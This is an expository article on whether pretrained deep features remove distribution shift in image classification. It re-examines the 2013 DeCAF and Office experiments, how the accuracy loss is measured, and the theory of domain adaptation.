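# Do State-of-the-Art Deep Features Remove Distribution Shift in Image Classification?

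## What it would mean for features to remove distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "mug" or "scissors". It learns from images that people have labelled, and it usually works well on new images of the same sort but often does worse on images of another sort. For example, a classifier trained on an online shop's product photos makes more mistakes on webcam images of the same kinds of object. A *domain* is a collection of images produced under shared conditions, such as one camera type, one hospital or one drawing style. The classifier is trained on labelled images from the *source domain* and is then used on images from the *target domain*. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two domains, whether in the images, how common the classes are, or how images relate to labels.

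Most people now build an image classifier by starting from a large network already trained on a great many pictures. They use the numbers it computes, its *deep features*, as input to a small classifier. Better features have greatly reduced the accuracy lost to distribution shift and have removed the loss in some cases, but not in general. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013), an early test of this approach, reported that the shift between two kinds of office photograph had become "largely non-existent", and some readers concluded that the problem was solved or close to it. That conclusion should be safer now, because pretrained networks have improved enormously since 2013, but it is still too strong.

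Recent features have reduced the loss of accuracy under distribution shift but have not removed it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares the network of that name with its predecessor, DINOv2. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose by about a point, from 87.3% to 88.4%. On ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs that were not used to train the classifier, it rose from 66.4% to 79.0%. Yet on sketches of the ImageNet classes, the newer network reached only 71.3%. *Stranger Things* (2026) covers a more ordinary situation, objects in unusual surroundings. With a smaller DINOv3 network, it reports a gap of 23.9 points between typical and atypical scenes, and the best of the training remedies tested still left a gap of 6.0 points.

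### From pixels to a class

To compute the deep features of a photograph of a mug with the largest version of DINOv3, software first resizes the photograph to 512 × 512 pixels and cuts it into 1,024 squares, each 16 pixels wide. The network turns each square into a list of numbers and adds one extra list for the picture as a whole. It then passes all the lists through many layers that mix information between them. By the last layer, the extra list summarizes the whole picture in 4,096 numbers. These numbers are the photograph's deep features, and the network is called the *backbone*.

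A *linear probe* turns the features into a class. For each class *k* it holds a list of weights *w*ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ, and from the features *z* it computes a score

*s*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *z* + *b*ₖ,

that is, each feature times its weight, all added up. The class with the highest score wins. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes this comes to about 4.1 million adjustable numbers, against some 7 billion in the backbone, and training changes only the probe. Because the backbone stays fixed, each image needs to pass through it only once. The researchers behind *CanViT* (2026), who trained probes for five smaller versions of DINOv3, stored all the summary lists on disk before they began training any probe. There are stronger classifiers than a linear one, and *DINOv2* (2023) concedes that a linear boundary may fail to separate the classes. The attraction is that so simple a classifier is easy to reproduce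 and leaves most of the credit or blame with the features.

The 2013 procedure was much the same. Donahue and colleagues fed a 224 × 224 crop through five convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, and then through layers that connect every input to every output. They took the values just before the network's final decision, or one layer earlier, and trained a linear classifier on them.

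This matters for shift because the probe has no access to the pixels. Two photographs of the same mug, one from a webcam and one from a good camera, may differ in nearly every pixel and still yield almost the same features. The distance between two domains therefore depends on the representation used to measure it, as *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation* (2014) points out for deep features in particular. This dependence is why it is reasonable to hope that better features could remove shift.

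The backbones that have counted as state of the art, in turn, are these:

- AlexNet (2012), an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, won that year's ImageNet competition. Donahue and colleagues used a close copy.
- ResNet (2016) is a family of much deeper networks in which shortcut connections between layers make training easier.
- CLIP (2021), from OpenAI, learned to match images with their captions. It can therefore do *zero-shot classification*, which means matching a picture to written class names with no training images for the task.
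- DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), from Meta, learned from images alone, without labels or captions. DINOv3's pretraining collection holds about 1.7 billion images.
- SigLIP 2 (2025), from Google DeepMind, develops the CLIP approach. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, describe a training collection of 10 billion web images and 12 billion accompanying texts in 109 languages.

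DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 were still the usual points of comparison in 2026. *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes SigLIP 2 as the frontier encoder for images and text, and *RADIO1D* (July 2026) uses DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 as its two specialists. However, in *TIPSv2* (2026), a newer encoder beats DINOv3 on four of six evaluations at equal model size.

### How two domains can differ

If *x* is an image and *y* is its label, a domain is a probability distribution over pairs (*x*, *y*). Two of these distributions can differ in more than one way, and statisticians have a name for each kind of difference. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains these terms.

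In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for any given image does not. The textbook's example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A backbone can help directly here by giving drawn and photographed cats similar features.

In label shift, the classes keep their appearance but change in frequency. Umbrellas look the same in April and August, but in many cities street photographs from one of those months contain far more of them. Beery (2024) points out in *Out-of-distribution generalization* that each fixed wildlife camera records its own mix of classes. Class frequencies can also differ greatly across hospital datasets. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in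 a dataset called iCAD.

It is less obvious what features could do about that. Suppose a classifier fitted to Duke's proportions gives an image an even chance of being malignant, and suppose malignant masses look the same at every site, as do benign ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds should be multiplied by (27/76) ÷ (36/42), or about 0.41, at Emory, which lowers the chance of malignancy to 29%. In the iCAD dataset, the same image would have a chance above 99%. The image and its features are the same in each case, so the correction has to come from knowledge of the class frequencies. Better features do help indirectly, by leaving fewer images in doubt. A chance of 99.9% at Duke drops only to 99.8% at Emory.

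Concept shift is a change in the relation between image and label. The textbook's example is the name for soft drinks, which varies by region in the United States. The same photograph of a glass of cola should be labelled "soda" in one place and "pop" in another. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro et al., 2020) uses the term annotation shift for cases in which health centres follow different grading scales or employ annotators with different levels of experience. No backbone can correct these differences in labelling, because identical pixels produce identical features, and a probe gives identical features the same label.

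Real domains seldom differ in only one of these ways. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model developed on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, then used on ordinary hospital scans of men of a different age. Both image quality and anatomy change. If the training data include both sets of scans, the model may even learn that image quality predicts cancer.

### What "the shift is gone" can mean

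Someone who says that features have removed the shift may mean that the classifier loses no accuracy in the target domain. They may mean that one can no longer tell from the features which domain an image came from. Or they may mean that *domain adaptation* no longer helps. Domain adaptation is any method that uses target images, labelled or not, to improve a classifier trained on the source domain. None of these claims implies the others, so although Donahue and colleagues presented a plot of overlapping features next to their accuracies, neither result confirms the other.

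Features can reveal an image's domain without any loss of accuracy across domains. For example, a backbone could reduce every image to two numbers, one that is high for mugs and low for scissors whatever the camera, and another that is high for webcam images and low for images from a good camera whatever the object. A probe that gives the second number no weight would classify images from both domains perfectly, and adaptation could not improve on it, even though the second number identifies the domain. Harmless shifts also occur in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, lists several that cause no appreciable drop in performance, including object recognition for self-driving cars across locations.

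The textbook example of the opposite case is a target domain that contains exactly the same cat and dog pictures as the source domain, but with every label swapped. No test on the features could tell the domains apart, yet accuracy would fall from 100% to zero. Unlabelled target images would not help, but a handful of labelled ones would be enough to fix the classifier. A more realistic case is a partial mismatch, where the features of the two domains overlap closely but some target mugs lie where the source scissors are. Theoretical bounds on error in a new domain therefore need a further term besides the difference between the domains' feature distributions.

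Adaptation can help even where no shift exists, because labelled target images are also extra training data. A classifier trained on five images of mugs will probably improve with twenty more, wherever they come from. In the case that Donahue and colleagues described as largely free of shift, adding labelled target images still raised accuracy from 91.5% to 94.8%. A gain from adaptation is therefore weak evidence that shift was lowering accuracy.

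The failure of an adaptation method also doesn't show that the shift did no harm. In the tumour images that Koh and colleagues took from several hospitals, a standard network scored 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one. CORAL, a method that pushes the features of different domains towards the same means and covariances, scored 59.5% at the new hospital, with wide variation between runs. CORAL had images only from the training hospitals, so this tested a relative of domain adaptation, but it still shows that a method can fail to recover a real loss. Castro and colleagues warn that adaptation can fail or do damage when class frequencies change, as the breast masses illustrate. If about half the source cases are malignant and nearly all the target cases are, a method that forces the two sets of features to coincide must give many malignant target images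 the same features as benign source images.

### Measuring the loss

Whether accuracy is lost depends on what one compares with. *Source-only accuracy* is a classifier's accuracy on the target domain when it was trained without any target images. The *accuracy drop* is the classifier's accuracy on held-out source images minus its source-only accuracy. The drop is easy to compute because both numbers come from one classifier, and it is the figure papers report most often.

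This comparison uses two different sets of images, and one set may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields. Some regions plant wheat more densely, and crowded heads are hard to detect even for a model trained on that region. Isolating the effect of shift requires keeping the test images fixed and changing the training images. One can do this by comparing against the *target-trained reference*, which is the accuracy on the target domain of a classifier trained on plentiful labelled target images.

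Some invented numbers show how much can depend on it. A classifier scores 90% at home and 70% abroad, a drop of 20 points. A second classifier of the same design, trained on target images, scores 75% abroad. Then

90 − 70 = (90 − 75) + (75 − 70) = 15 + 5.

Harder pictures account for 15 of the 20 points, and shift for only five. The drop can also understate the effect of shift. If a classifier scores 80% in both domains and the reference is 92%, shift lowers target accuracy by 12 points, but the drop is zero because the target pictures are easier. Real comparisons can be misleading in similar ways. In the tests by Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv3 scores 91.1% on artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The renditions cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, so these scores don't show that paintings are easier to recognise than photographs.

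A reference score helps show how much of a classifier's error comes from distribution shift. In one of Koh and colleagues' datasets, the task is to recognise from microscope images which genetic change cells have undergone. The classifier is right 29.9% of the time on new experimental batches, but accuracy is still only 39.8% when the training set includes images from those batches. Shift therefore accounts for about ten points of lost accuracy, and most of the errors would have happened without it.

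Good references are rare because a fair one needs about as many labelled target images as there are source images, and anyone with that many would have little need for the source domain. Koh and colleagues never had enough to train a reference on target images alone for any of their datasets. Where they could, they trained on a mixture of source and target images instead, which may put the reference somewhat too low, since the model has to fit both domains at once. Too few labels can make the reference worthless. In the 2013 experiments, a classifier trained on the few labelled webcam images scored 78%, while one trained on the other camera's images scored 91%. Using the first as the reference would imply that shift improved accuracy by 13 points.

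A reference accuracy measured with the same frozen features is also limited by whatever those features leave out. If it is 75%, the target images may be too blurred for anyone to do better, or the backbone may have discarded the detail that separates the classes in this domain. A probe cannot distinguish these cases, but training the backbone on target images sometimes can, because a clear rise in accuracy would show that the images contained usable information that the probe could not extract from the frozen features.

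## Experiments on product photos and webcam images

The 2013 result came from a small collection of pictures called Office. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010), in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, put it together because they thought object-recognition research had largely overlooked domain shift. It covers 31 categories of things one might find in an office, such as mugs, staplers and desk chairs, in three domains:

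- Amazon consists of product photos from the online shop, about 90 per category. They have studio lighting and usually show the object from one standard viewpoint.
- DSLR consists of photographs taken in an office, in natural light, with a digital SLR camera at 4,288 × 2,848 pixels.
- Webcam consists of pictures from a simple webcam at 640 × 480 pixels, with visible noise and colour errors.

Saenko and colleagues report 4,652 images in total, which seems to include a side collection of 17 specific products. *Adaptiope* (Ringwald and Stiefelhagen, 2021) counts 4,110 images in the 31 categories alone: 2,817 from Amazon, 498 from the DSLR camera and 795 from the webcam.

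Webcam and DSLR show the same physical objects. Saenko and colleagues chose five objects per category, 155 in all, and photographed each with both cameras, about three times with the DSLR and about five times with the webcam. They describe this as a very controlled comparison, since little changes apart from the camera. The objects also differ between Amazon and Webcam, as do the viewpoint, background and lighting.

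The features of the time worked poorly under either change. Saenko and colleagues used SURF, a hand-designed method that finds distinctive spots in a greyscale image and describes the pattern around each one with 64 numbers. They matched each spot to the nearest of 800 typical patterns and represented the image by how often each pattern occurred, with no information about colour or position. They then gave each test image the label of the most similar training image. When trained on Amazon photos, this classifier scored 33% on other Amazon photos and 3% on Webcam, no better than guessing among 31 categories. Accuracy fell much less when the classifier was trained on DSLR photos, from 31% on DSLR to 25% on Webcam.

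### Deep features in place of SURF

Donahue and colleagues replaced the SURF counts with features from layer 6 of a network trained on ImageNet, two layers before its output. They otherwise followed the standard protocol, with 20 labelled training images per category from Amazon or eight from DSLR. Methods that use target labels get three webcam images per category. The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that keeps the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training images. The table gives its accuracy on Webcam, averaged over five random choices of training images.

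| Labelled training images per category | SURF | Deep features |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Amazon | 11.05% | 52.22% |
| 8 DSLR | 38.80% | 91.48% |
| 3 Webcam | 51.05% | 78.26% |
| 20 Amazon and 3 Webcam | 23.19% | 80.66% |
| 8 DSLR and 3 Webcam | 46.32% | 94.79% |

Between the two cameras, deep features cut the error rate from 61.2% to 8.5%. When the shift was from Amazon to Webcam, they cut it from 89.0% to 47.8%, so the classifier still misclassified almost half of the webcam pictures. The improvement seems to come from what the network learned on ImageNet, not from its design alone. When Donahue and colleagues gave the same network random weights and tried it on Caltech-101, another set of object photographs, it did about as well as hand-designed features.

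The table also shows that adding source images lowered accuracy with SURF but not with deep features. With SURF, adding DSLR images to the three webcam images per category lowered accuracy by about five points, and adding Amazon photos lowered it by 28. With deep features, the Amazon photos still don't help much. Adding a few labeled webcam images raises the Amazon-trained classifier from 52.22% to 80.66%, but the webcam images alone give 78.26%. The 2.4-point difference is about the size of the variation between random splits, so the roughly 620 product photos may have added nothing.

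### Why the DSLR-trained classifier beats the webcam-trained one

The DSLR-trained classifier's 13-point lead on Webcam is partly due to its larger training set, which has eight images per category instead of three. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues found the same ordering in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* when they trained the whole network instead of a separate classifier. Training on DSLR images gave 92.4% accuracy, and training on three webcam images per category gave 80.5%.

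The shared objects probably matter as well. Suppose each object has three DSLR images and five webcam images. Eight images drawn at random from a category's 15 DSLR images will include, on average, 4.6 of its five objects, while three drawn from its 25 webcam images will include 2.5. The DSLR training images therefore include nearly every object in the test, and the webcam training images include about half of them.

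The 91.48% therefore measures how accurately the classifier recognises familiar objects, such as a stapler it was trained on, through a worse camera. The experiment doesn't cover training a classifier in one office and using it in another, where the staplers will be different. When the source is Amazon, both the objects and the camera are new, so some of the gap between 91% and 52% may have nothing to do with cameras or lighting. Training on DSLR images of three staplers and testing on webcam images of the other two would separate the two effects. The dataset's web page, UMass Lowell's *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, offers the object identifiers needed for this, along with the SURF features.

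Resizing also reduces the difference between the cameras before the network receives the images. A DSLR photograph has about 12 million pixels and a webcam picture about 300,000, but Donahue and colleagues shrank all the images to 256 × 256, or about 65,000 pixels. This removes most of the extra detail in the DSLR images and probably averages out some of the webcam's noise, so the shift was a mild one for any features to overcome. Resizing can't explain why deep features did so much better than SURF, because Saenko and colleagues had also resized their images to a common width.

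Donahue and colleagues did not report accuracy on held-out DSLR images, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy drop between the cameras from their table. The remaining 8.5% of errors could come from shift, from hard pictures or from having only eight training images per category. Adaptation methods provide better evidence that the shift had almost gone. Donahue and colleagues tried three of them on the DSLR and webcam images. With deep features, all three did worse than simply pooling the labelled images from both domains, scoring between 88.40% and 93.25% against 94.79%. With SURF, two of the same three methods had beaten pooling by more than seven points. This is a reasonable sign that deep features had removed most of this shift.

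### Sixteen categories and a much larger source

The few hundred product photos in Amazon may have been too small a source domain. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2013) tested this in *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models* by using ImageNet itself as the source. They kept the 16 Office categories that also occur among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as backpack, keyboard and trash can. Amazon supplied 320 training photos for these categories, and ImageNet about 20,000. In both cases the features came from the same ImageNet-trained network, and the classifier was again an SVM. Each test used 160 webcam images, ten per category, and results were averaged over 20 random splits.

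Hoffman and colleagues also measured accuracy on images from the same domain as the training data, which makes it possible to calculate how much accuracy drops on a different domain. Layer 7 is the last layer before the network's output.

| Source and layer | Accuracy at home | Accuracy on Webcam | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, layer 6 | 78.6% | 50.28% | 28.3 |
| Amazon, layer 7 | 80.2% | 54.08% | 26.1 |
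| ImageNet, layer 6 | 62.50% | 53.51% | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, layer 7 | 74.50% | 59.15% | 15.4 |

Training on ImageNet instead of product photos shrinks the drop at layer 6 from 28.3 points to 9.0, but only 3.2 points of that 19.3-point reduction come from better results on Webcam. The other 16.1 come from lower accuracy on the training domain, probably because ImageNet photographs are harder to classify than tidy product shots. At layer 7 the drop shrinks by 10.8 points, of which 5.7 come from lower accuracy on the training domain and 5.1 from better results on Webcam. Sixty times as many labelled photos therefore raised accuracy on Webcam by three to five points.

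The drop can also grow while the classifier gets better. With ImageNet as the source, moving from layer 6 to layer 7 raises accuracy on Webcam by 5.6 points, but the drop grows by 6.4 points because accuracy on ImageNet rises even more. Choosing the features with the smaller drop would therefore mean using layer 6, which gives a worse webcam classifier.

These scores cover 16 categories, so they are not directly comparable with Donahue and colleagues' 52.22%, which covers all 31. Choosing among fewer categories should be easier, but the Amazon-trained classifier did no better. One possible reason is that Hoffman and colleagues had no spare labelled images for tuning the SVM and left its main setting at the default.

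### One webcam image per category

Hoffman and colleagues then trained a classifier on 16 webcam images, one for each category. On webcam test images, it scored 64.97% with layer-7 features, while the classifier trained on 320 Amazon photos, 20 per category, scored 54.08%. With layer-6 features, the scores were 62.28% and 50.28%.

The repeated objects might seem to explain this, because some test images show the very object in the training image. If each object has five webcam images, then four of the 24 images left in a category show the same object as the training image, or one in six. Suppose the classifier gets every one of those right. To reach 64.97% overall it must still be right on

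(64.97 − 16.67) ÷ 0.8333 ≈ 58%

of the images that show other objects. That is less impressive than 65%, but it is still above 54%, even under the least favourable assumption. The webcam images may have other things in common, such as the same desks and lamps in the background, and the calculation can't exclude that. A real user's camera would often have a fixed background too, so in some settings this is an advantage one could actually use.

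The result doesn't hold for every source. A classifier trained only on 20,000 ImageNet photos, with the network's final 1,000 class scores as features, reached 66.23% on Webcam, slightly higher than the 63.13% for one trained on 16 webcam images.

Combining the two kinds of image gives a more direct test of whether shift remains. When Hoffman and colleagues simply pooled the Amazon photos with the 16 webcam images, weighting them so that each domain counted equally, accuracy at layer 7 was 65.82%, less than a point above the webcam images alone. A method by Hal Daumé III reached 72.09% with the same images and labels. It gives the classifier three copies of the features, one shared by both domains and one reserved for each. For an image *x*, the classifier receives

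(*x*, *x*, 0) if *x* comes from the source, and (*x*, 0, *x*) if it comes from the target.

The weights on the first copy have to work for both domains, and the weights on each of the other copies can correct them for one domain. There would be little to correct if product photos and webcam images of the same class had the same features, so the six-point gain suggests that their features differed. The same method had done worse than pooling in Donahue and colleagues' test with DSLR and Webcam, as expected if little shift remained between the two cameras.

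Hoffman and colleagues also tried two methods that use webcam images without labels. Each finds the 100 directions in which each domain's features vary most, then aligns the two sets of directions. With Amazon as the source and layer-7 features, neither method helped. With ImageNet as the source, accuracy rose from 59.15% to 67.97% with one method and 66.08% with the other. Extra labels can't explain the gain, since there were none. This suggests that part of the loss from ImageNet to Webcam came from a mismatch between the two domains' features, which an adaptation method could repair. Alternatively, reducing thousands of numbers to 100 may have helped an untuned classifier regardless of shift.

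Hoffman and colleagues concluded that one labelled image per category could raise accuracy on Webcam to the level achieved on the source dataset. This is roughly true when the source is ImageNet. Daumé's method, applied to the network's final class scores, reached 77.15% on Webcam, compared with 74.50% for the layer-7 classifier on ImageNet. When the source was Amazon, the method's best result on Webcam was 72.09%, eight points below the accuracy on Amazon itself. Accuracy also depends on how the labels are used, since fine-tuning the whole ImageNet network on the 16 webcam images lowered its accuracy from 66% to 61%.

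### How the claim changed in later papers

Donahue and colleagues claimed less than was later attributed to them. In the caption of their results table, they used the words "largely non-existent" only for the shift from DSLR to Webcam. In the main text, they wrote that their features had "removed some of the domain bias" between those two domains. They did not claim that the shift from Amazon had gone, and their result of 52.22% on that shift would have been evidence against such a claim.

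Two months later Hoffman and colleagues, five of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, wrote that deep features had "effectively removed the bias in some" of the Office settings. Donahue and colleagues had tested two settings, and the description fits one of them. Hoffman and colleagues' own conclusion, from the experiments with Amazon and ImageNet, was that training a deep network on a large dataset "reduces, but does not remove, dataset bias". (Dataset bias was the usual name for the differences between image collections.)

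*Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) repeats both sentences, with the cautious one in the abstract and the bolder one in the introduction. It also presents a method that raised Amazon-to-Webcam accuracy from 52.2% to 59.4% without target labels. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, by Tzeng and colleagues, keeps the cautious sentence and adds that deep features greatly reduce the effect of resolution and lighting. That addition is probably the best short description of the 2013 result, because it specifies the kind of difference between the two cameras.

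The idea that the whole problem was nearly solved is harder to attribute to anyone. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues wrote in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) that earlier work "seemed to imply" it, and objected that the evidence came mostly from controlled cases. None of the Office papers discussed here makes the general claim outright. But a reader who remembered the caption in Donahue and colleagues' paper and forgot the Amazon column could easily have believed it. Many people read that paper, which won the Test of Time Award at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

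### What so small a dataset can show

Hoffman and colleagues give an uncertainty of 1.7 points for the 54.08% that the Amazon-trained classifier scored on Webcam. This reflects the luck of which images ended up in each random split. It leaves out the fact that every split draws on the same 80 objects, five for each of 16 categories. In the worst case, all the pictures of an object succeed or fail together, and the sample is really 80 objects instead of several hundred images. The standard error would then be

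√(0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 80) ≈ 0.056,

or about 5.6 points. A drop of 26 points is far too large to put down to chance even then, so Office is big enough to show that a large loss remained.

It is much less suited to showing that a loss has disappeared. The same calculation for 91.48% on 155 objects gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a real loss of three or four points between the cameras could go unnoticed, and a loss of that size would matter in many applications. The objects also come from a single collection effort, with one webcam and one DSLR camera. A second webcam in another building might have produced different results, and resampling the existing data cannot show whether it would have.

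Some categories contain very few images. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) reports 12 DSLR images of backpacks, so the standard protocol trains on two thirds of them. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found only seven DSLR images of rulers, one fewer than the protocol requires.

The labels are another concern, at least in the Amazon domain. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found a laptop labelled as a backpack, 71 exact duplicates, and many pictures that show a monitor and a computer together but carry only one label. Some categories also differ between domains. Amazon's "bike helmet" category includes motorcycle helmets, while the other two domains include only bicycle helmets, and its "desk chair" category covers a wider range of seats. Ringwald and Stiefelhagen replaced 834 of the 2,817 Amazon images and repeated the tests with ResNet-50. With Amazon as the source, accuracy on Webcam rose only from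 75.1% to 76.8%, so bad labels are unlikely to explain the loss that Donahue and Hoffman and their colleagues saw in that direction. From Webcam to Amazon, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 74.1%, which means that about ten points of the apparent failure to generalise came from faults in the test images and their labels.

The deep features had also benefited from pretraining on ImageNet, which, as *Domain Separation Networks* notes, essentially brings in another source domain. The network had trained on about 1,200 labelled photos for each ImageNet class, and 16 of the 31 Office categories are among those classes. Good results on Office could thus partly reflect earlier training on the same kinds of object, and might not carry over to categories missing from the pretraining data. This makes the Amazon result more telling, because all 16 categories in Hoffman and colleagues' experiments were ones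 the network had trained on, and accuracy still fell by 26 points or more.

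## What theory says about features and error in a new domain

The Office experiments measured how much accuracy one network's features lost between a few particular domains, but the results don't establish what would happen in an untested domain. Mathematical work on domain adaptation gives an upper limit on target error in the general case, but part of that limit depends on target labels that the user of a classifier usually lacks.

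The best-known limit comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers problems with two classes. Later papers, several of which *On the Transferability and Discriminability of Repersentation Learning in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists, extend it to many classes and to other measures of distance. Applied to a fixed backbone, it holds for every linear probe *h* that one could train on the features:

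*E*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *E*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

*E*ₛ(*h*) and *E*ₜ(*h*) are the probe's error rates in the source and target domains. The *domain divergence* *d* measures how far the features of the two domains differ in ways that matter to linear probes. Any two probes disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these fractions over all pairs of probes, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single probe can reach.

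A made-up example shows why the limit holds. One probe is wrong on 5% of source images, and the best single probe for both domains is wrong on 3% of source images and 6% of target images. The two probes can disagree on at most 8% of source images, because one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. If *d* is 0.2, their disagreement can rise by at most 10 points in the target domain, to 18%. Adding the best probe's 6% target error limits the first probe's target error to 24%, which is the sum of its source error (5%), the best probe's combined error (9%) and the rise in disagreement (10 points).

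Better features can lower all three terms. Source error falls if the features separate the classes more cleanly, *d* falls if they ignore the camera and the lighting, and *λ* falls if mugs from both domains end up on the same side of some boundary. But a backbone can also lower *d* by throwing information away, and this may raise *λ*. In the extreme case, if it outputs the same numbers for every image, *d* is zero, but no probe can tell a mug from a pair of scissors. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) proves a general version of this. Fixing the features can never raise the divergence or lower *λ*, compared with letting classifiers choose their own features.

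Estimating *λ* requires labelled target images, which are as scarce here as they are for a target-trained reference. Ben-David and colleagues left *λ* out of their experiments on classifying product reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They reasoned that a classifier relying on words of praise and complaint should work for any product. It is plausible that a classifier could also rely on shared features in photographs of mugs, but this remains an assumption.

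### Estimating the divergence

The divergence requires no labels. In an earlier paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, estimated it by mixing equal numbers of source and target examples and training a classifier to tell which domain each one came from. If this domain classifier is wrong on a fraction *e* of the examples, the estimate is

2(1 − 2*e*).

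The divergence is zero when the classifier can only guess (*e* = 0.5) and reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier is always right.

This was tested on text, with financial news as the source domain and biomedical abstracts as the target. The task was to label each word with its part of speech. The domain classifier's error in the table follows from the formula.

| Features | Domain classifier's error | Estimated divergence | Labelling error on target |
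|---|---|---|---|
| Original word features | 5% | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations of them | 44% | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Combinations built from words that behave alike in both domains | 45% | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The last two sets of features hide the domain almost equally well, but the random combinations lead to more than twice as many errors because they lose much of the information that distinguishes nouns from verbs. The original features reveal the domain 95% of the time, yet their error is only 3.7 points higher than that of the best set. Low divergence therefore helps little unless the features also keep the information about the classes, and high divergence does not necessarily add much error.

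The estimate may also be too low. A trained domain classifier may miss a difference that a better one would find, and a linear one can detect only simpler differences than the disagreements between pairs of probes that define *d*. Ben-David and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as a lower bound on the divergence, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound.

The full theorem also adds an allowance for having only a sample of images. The allowance grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family of classifiers can produce. For a two-class linear probe on the 4,096 features of the largest DINOv3, the VC dimension is 4,097. With a million unlabelled images from each domain, the allowance is about 1.4, or 140%. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. It shows which quantities matter, but it can't guarantee the accuracy of a modern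 classifier.

### Identical features, opposite labels

Target error can be high even when source error and divergence are both zero. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a small example. Suppose a single number describes each image. Source images are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and target images from 1 to 2. An image shows a mug if its number lies between −½ and 1½, and scissors otherwise. This rule is correct in both domains.

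Now a backbone adds 1 to every source number and subtracts 1 from every target number. Both domains then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the source mugs now lie above ½ and the target mugs lie below it. A classifier that answers "mug" above ½ is right on every source image and wrong on every target image. Any classifier's answer at a given point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its source and target error rates always sum to 1. The bound still holds, because the backbone has raised *λ* from 0 to 1.

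One can object that no sensible backbone would do this. Ben-David and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that cases of this general kind exist, but did not expect them in realistic problems. Johansson and colleagues give an example that is harder to dismiss, translated here into photographs. In the source domain, every mug stands on a pale table and every pair of scissors lies on a dark one. In the target domain, the tables are swapped. Each class makes up half of both domains. One backbone keeps only the shape of the object, and another keeps only the colour of the table. Each backbone's features have the same distribution in both domains, and each backbone allows a probe to classify the source images perfectly. In the target domain, the probe is always right with the first backbone and always wrong with the second.

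Labelled source images and unlabelled target images are equally consistent with both backbones. Choosing between the backbones requires knowing that a mug is defined by its shape and not by the colour of the table. A person knows this, and a backbone may have learned it from photographs of mugs on many kinds of table. The knowledge must come from outside the two domains, and more unlabelled target images of the same kind would not supply it.

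### When class frequencies differ

Matching features also cause errors when class frequencies differ, as the breast masses illustrated, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum error. Suppose half of the source images but 90% of the target images belong to class A. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must predict A equally often in both. Call this rate *q*. A classifier that predicts A for a fraction *q* of images, when the true fraction is 0.9, must be wrong on at least |0.9 − *q*| of them. The same reasoning applies to the source domain, so

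*E*ₛ + *E*ₜ ≥ |0.5 − *q*| + |0.9 − *q*| ≥ 0.4.

A classifier that is perfect on source images has *q* = 0.5 and can reach at most 60% accuracy on target images. A classifier with *q* = 0.7 can reach at most 80% in each domain. In the breast mass data, 46% of Duke cases and nearly 100% of iCAD cases were malignant, so the two error rates would sum to at least 0.53.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this inequality for groups of people instead of image domains, but the mathematics is the same. The paper by Zhao and colleagues gives a looser limit of only about 0.07 in this example. Neither result depends on how good the backbone is. The limit weakens if the features match only approximately. If the classifier can predict A ten percentage points more often in the target domain than in the source domain, the sum need only be 0.3.

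This matters most for methods that train features to hide the domain. A *domain-adversarial network* trains its features so that its domain classifier fails while its object classifier still succeeds on source images. Zhao and colleagues tested such a network on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits with different class frequencies. In all four tests, target accuracy rose quickly in about the first ten training iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. That pattern fits the theory, though we can't tell from the curves alone whether the differences in class frequencies caused the decline.

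A more recent experiment suggests that class frequencies are not the only possible cause. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and matched the features of each class separately, so the argument about frequencies doesn't apply. As the matching grew stronger, a classifier's accuracy at recognising the domain fell almost to chance. Target accuracy peaked at a moderate strength and then collapsed, apparently because strong matching also removed information about the classes.

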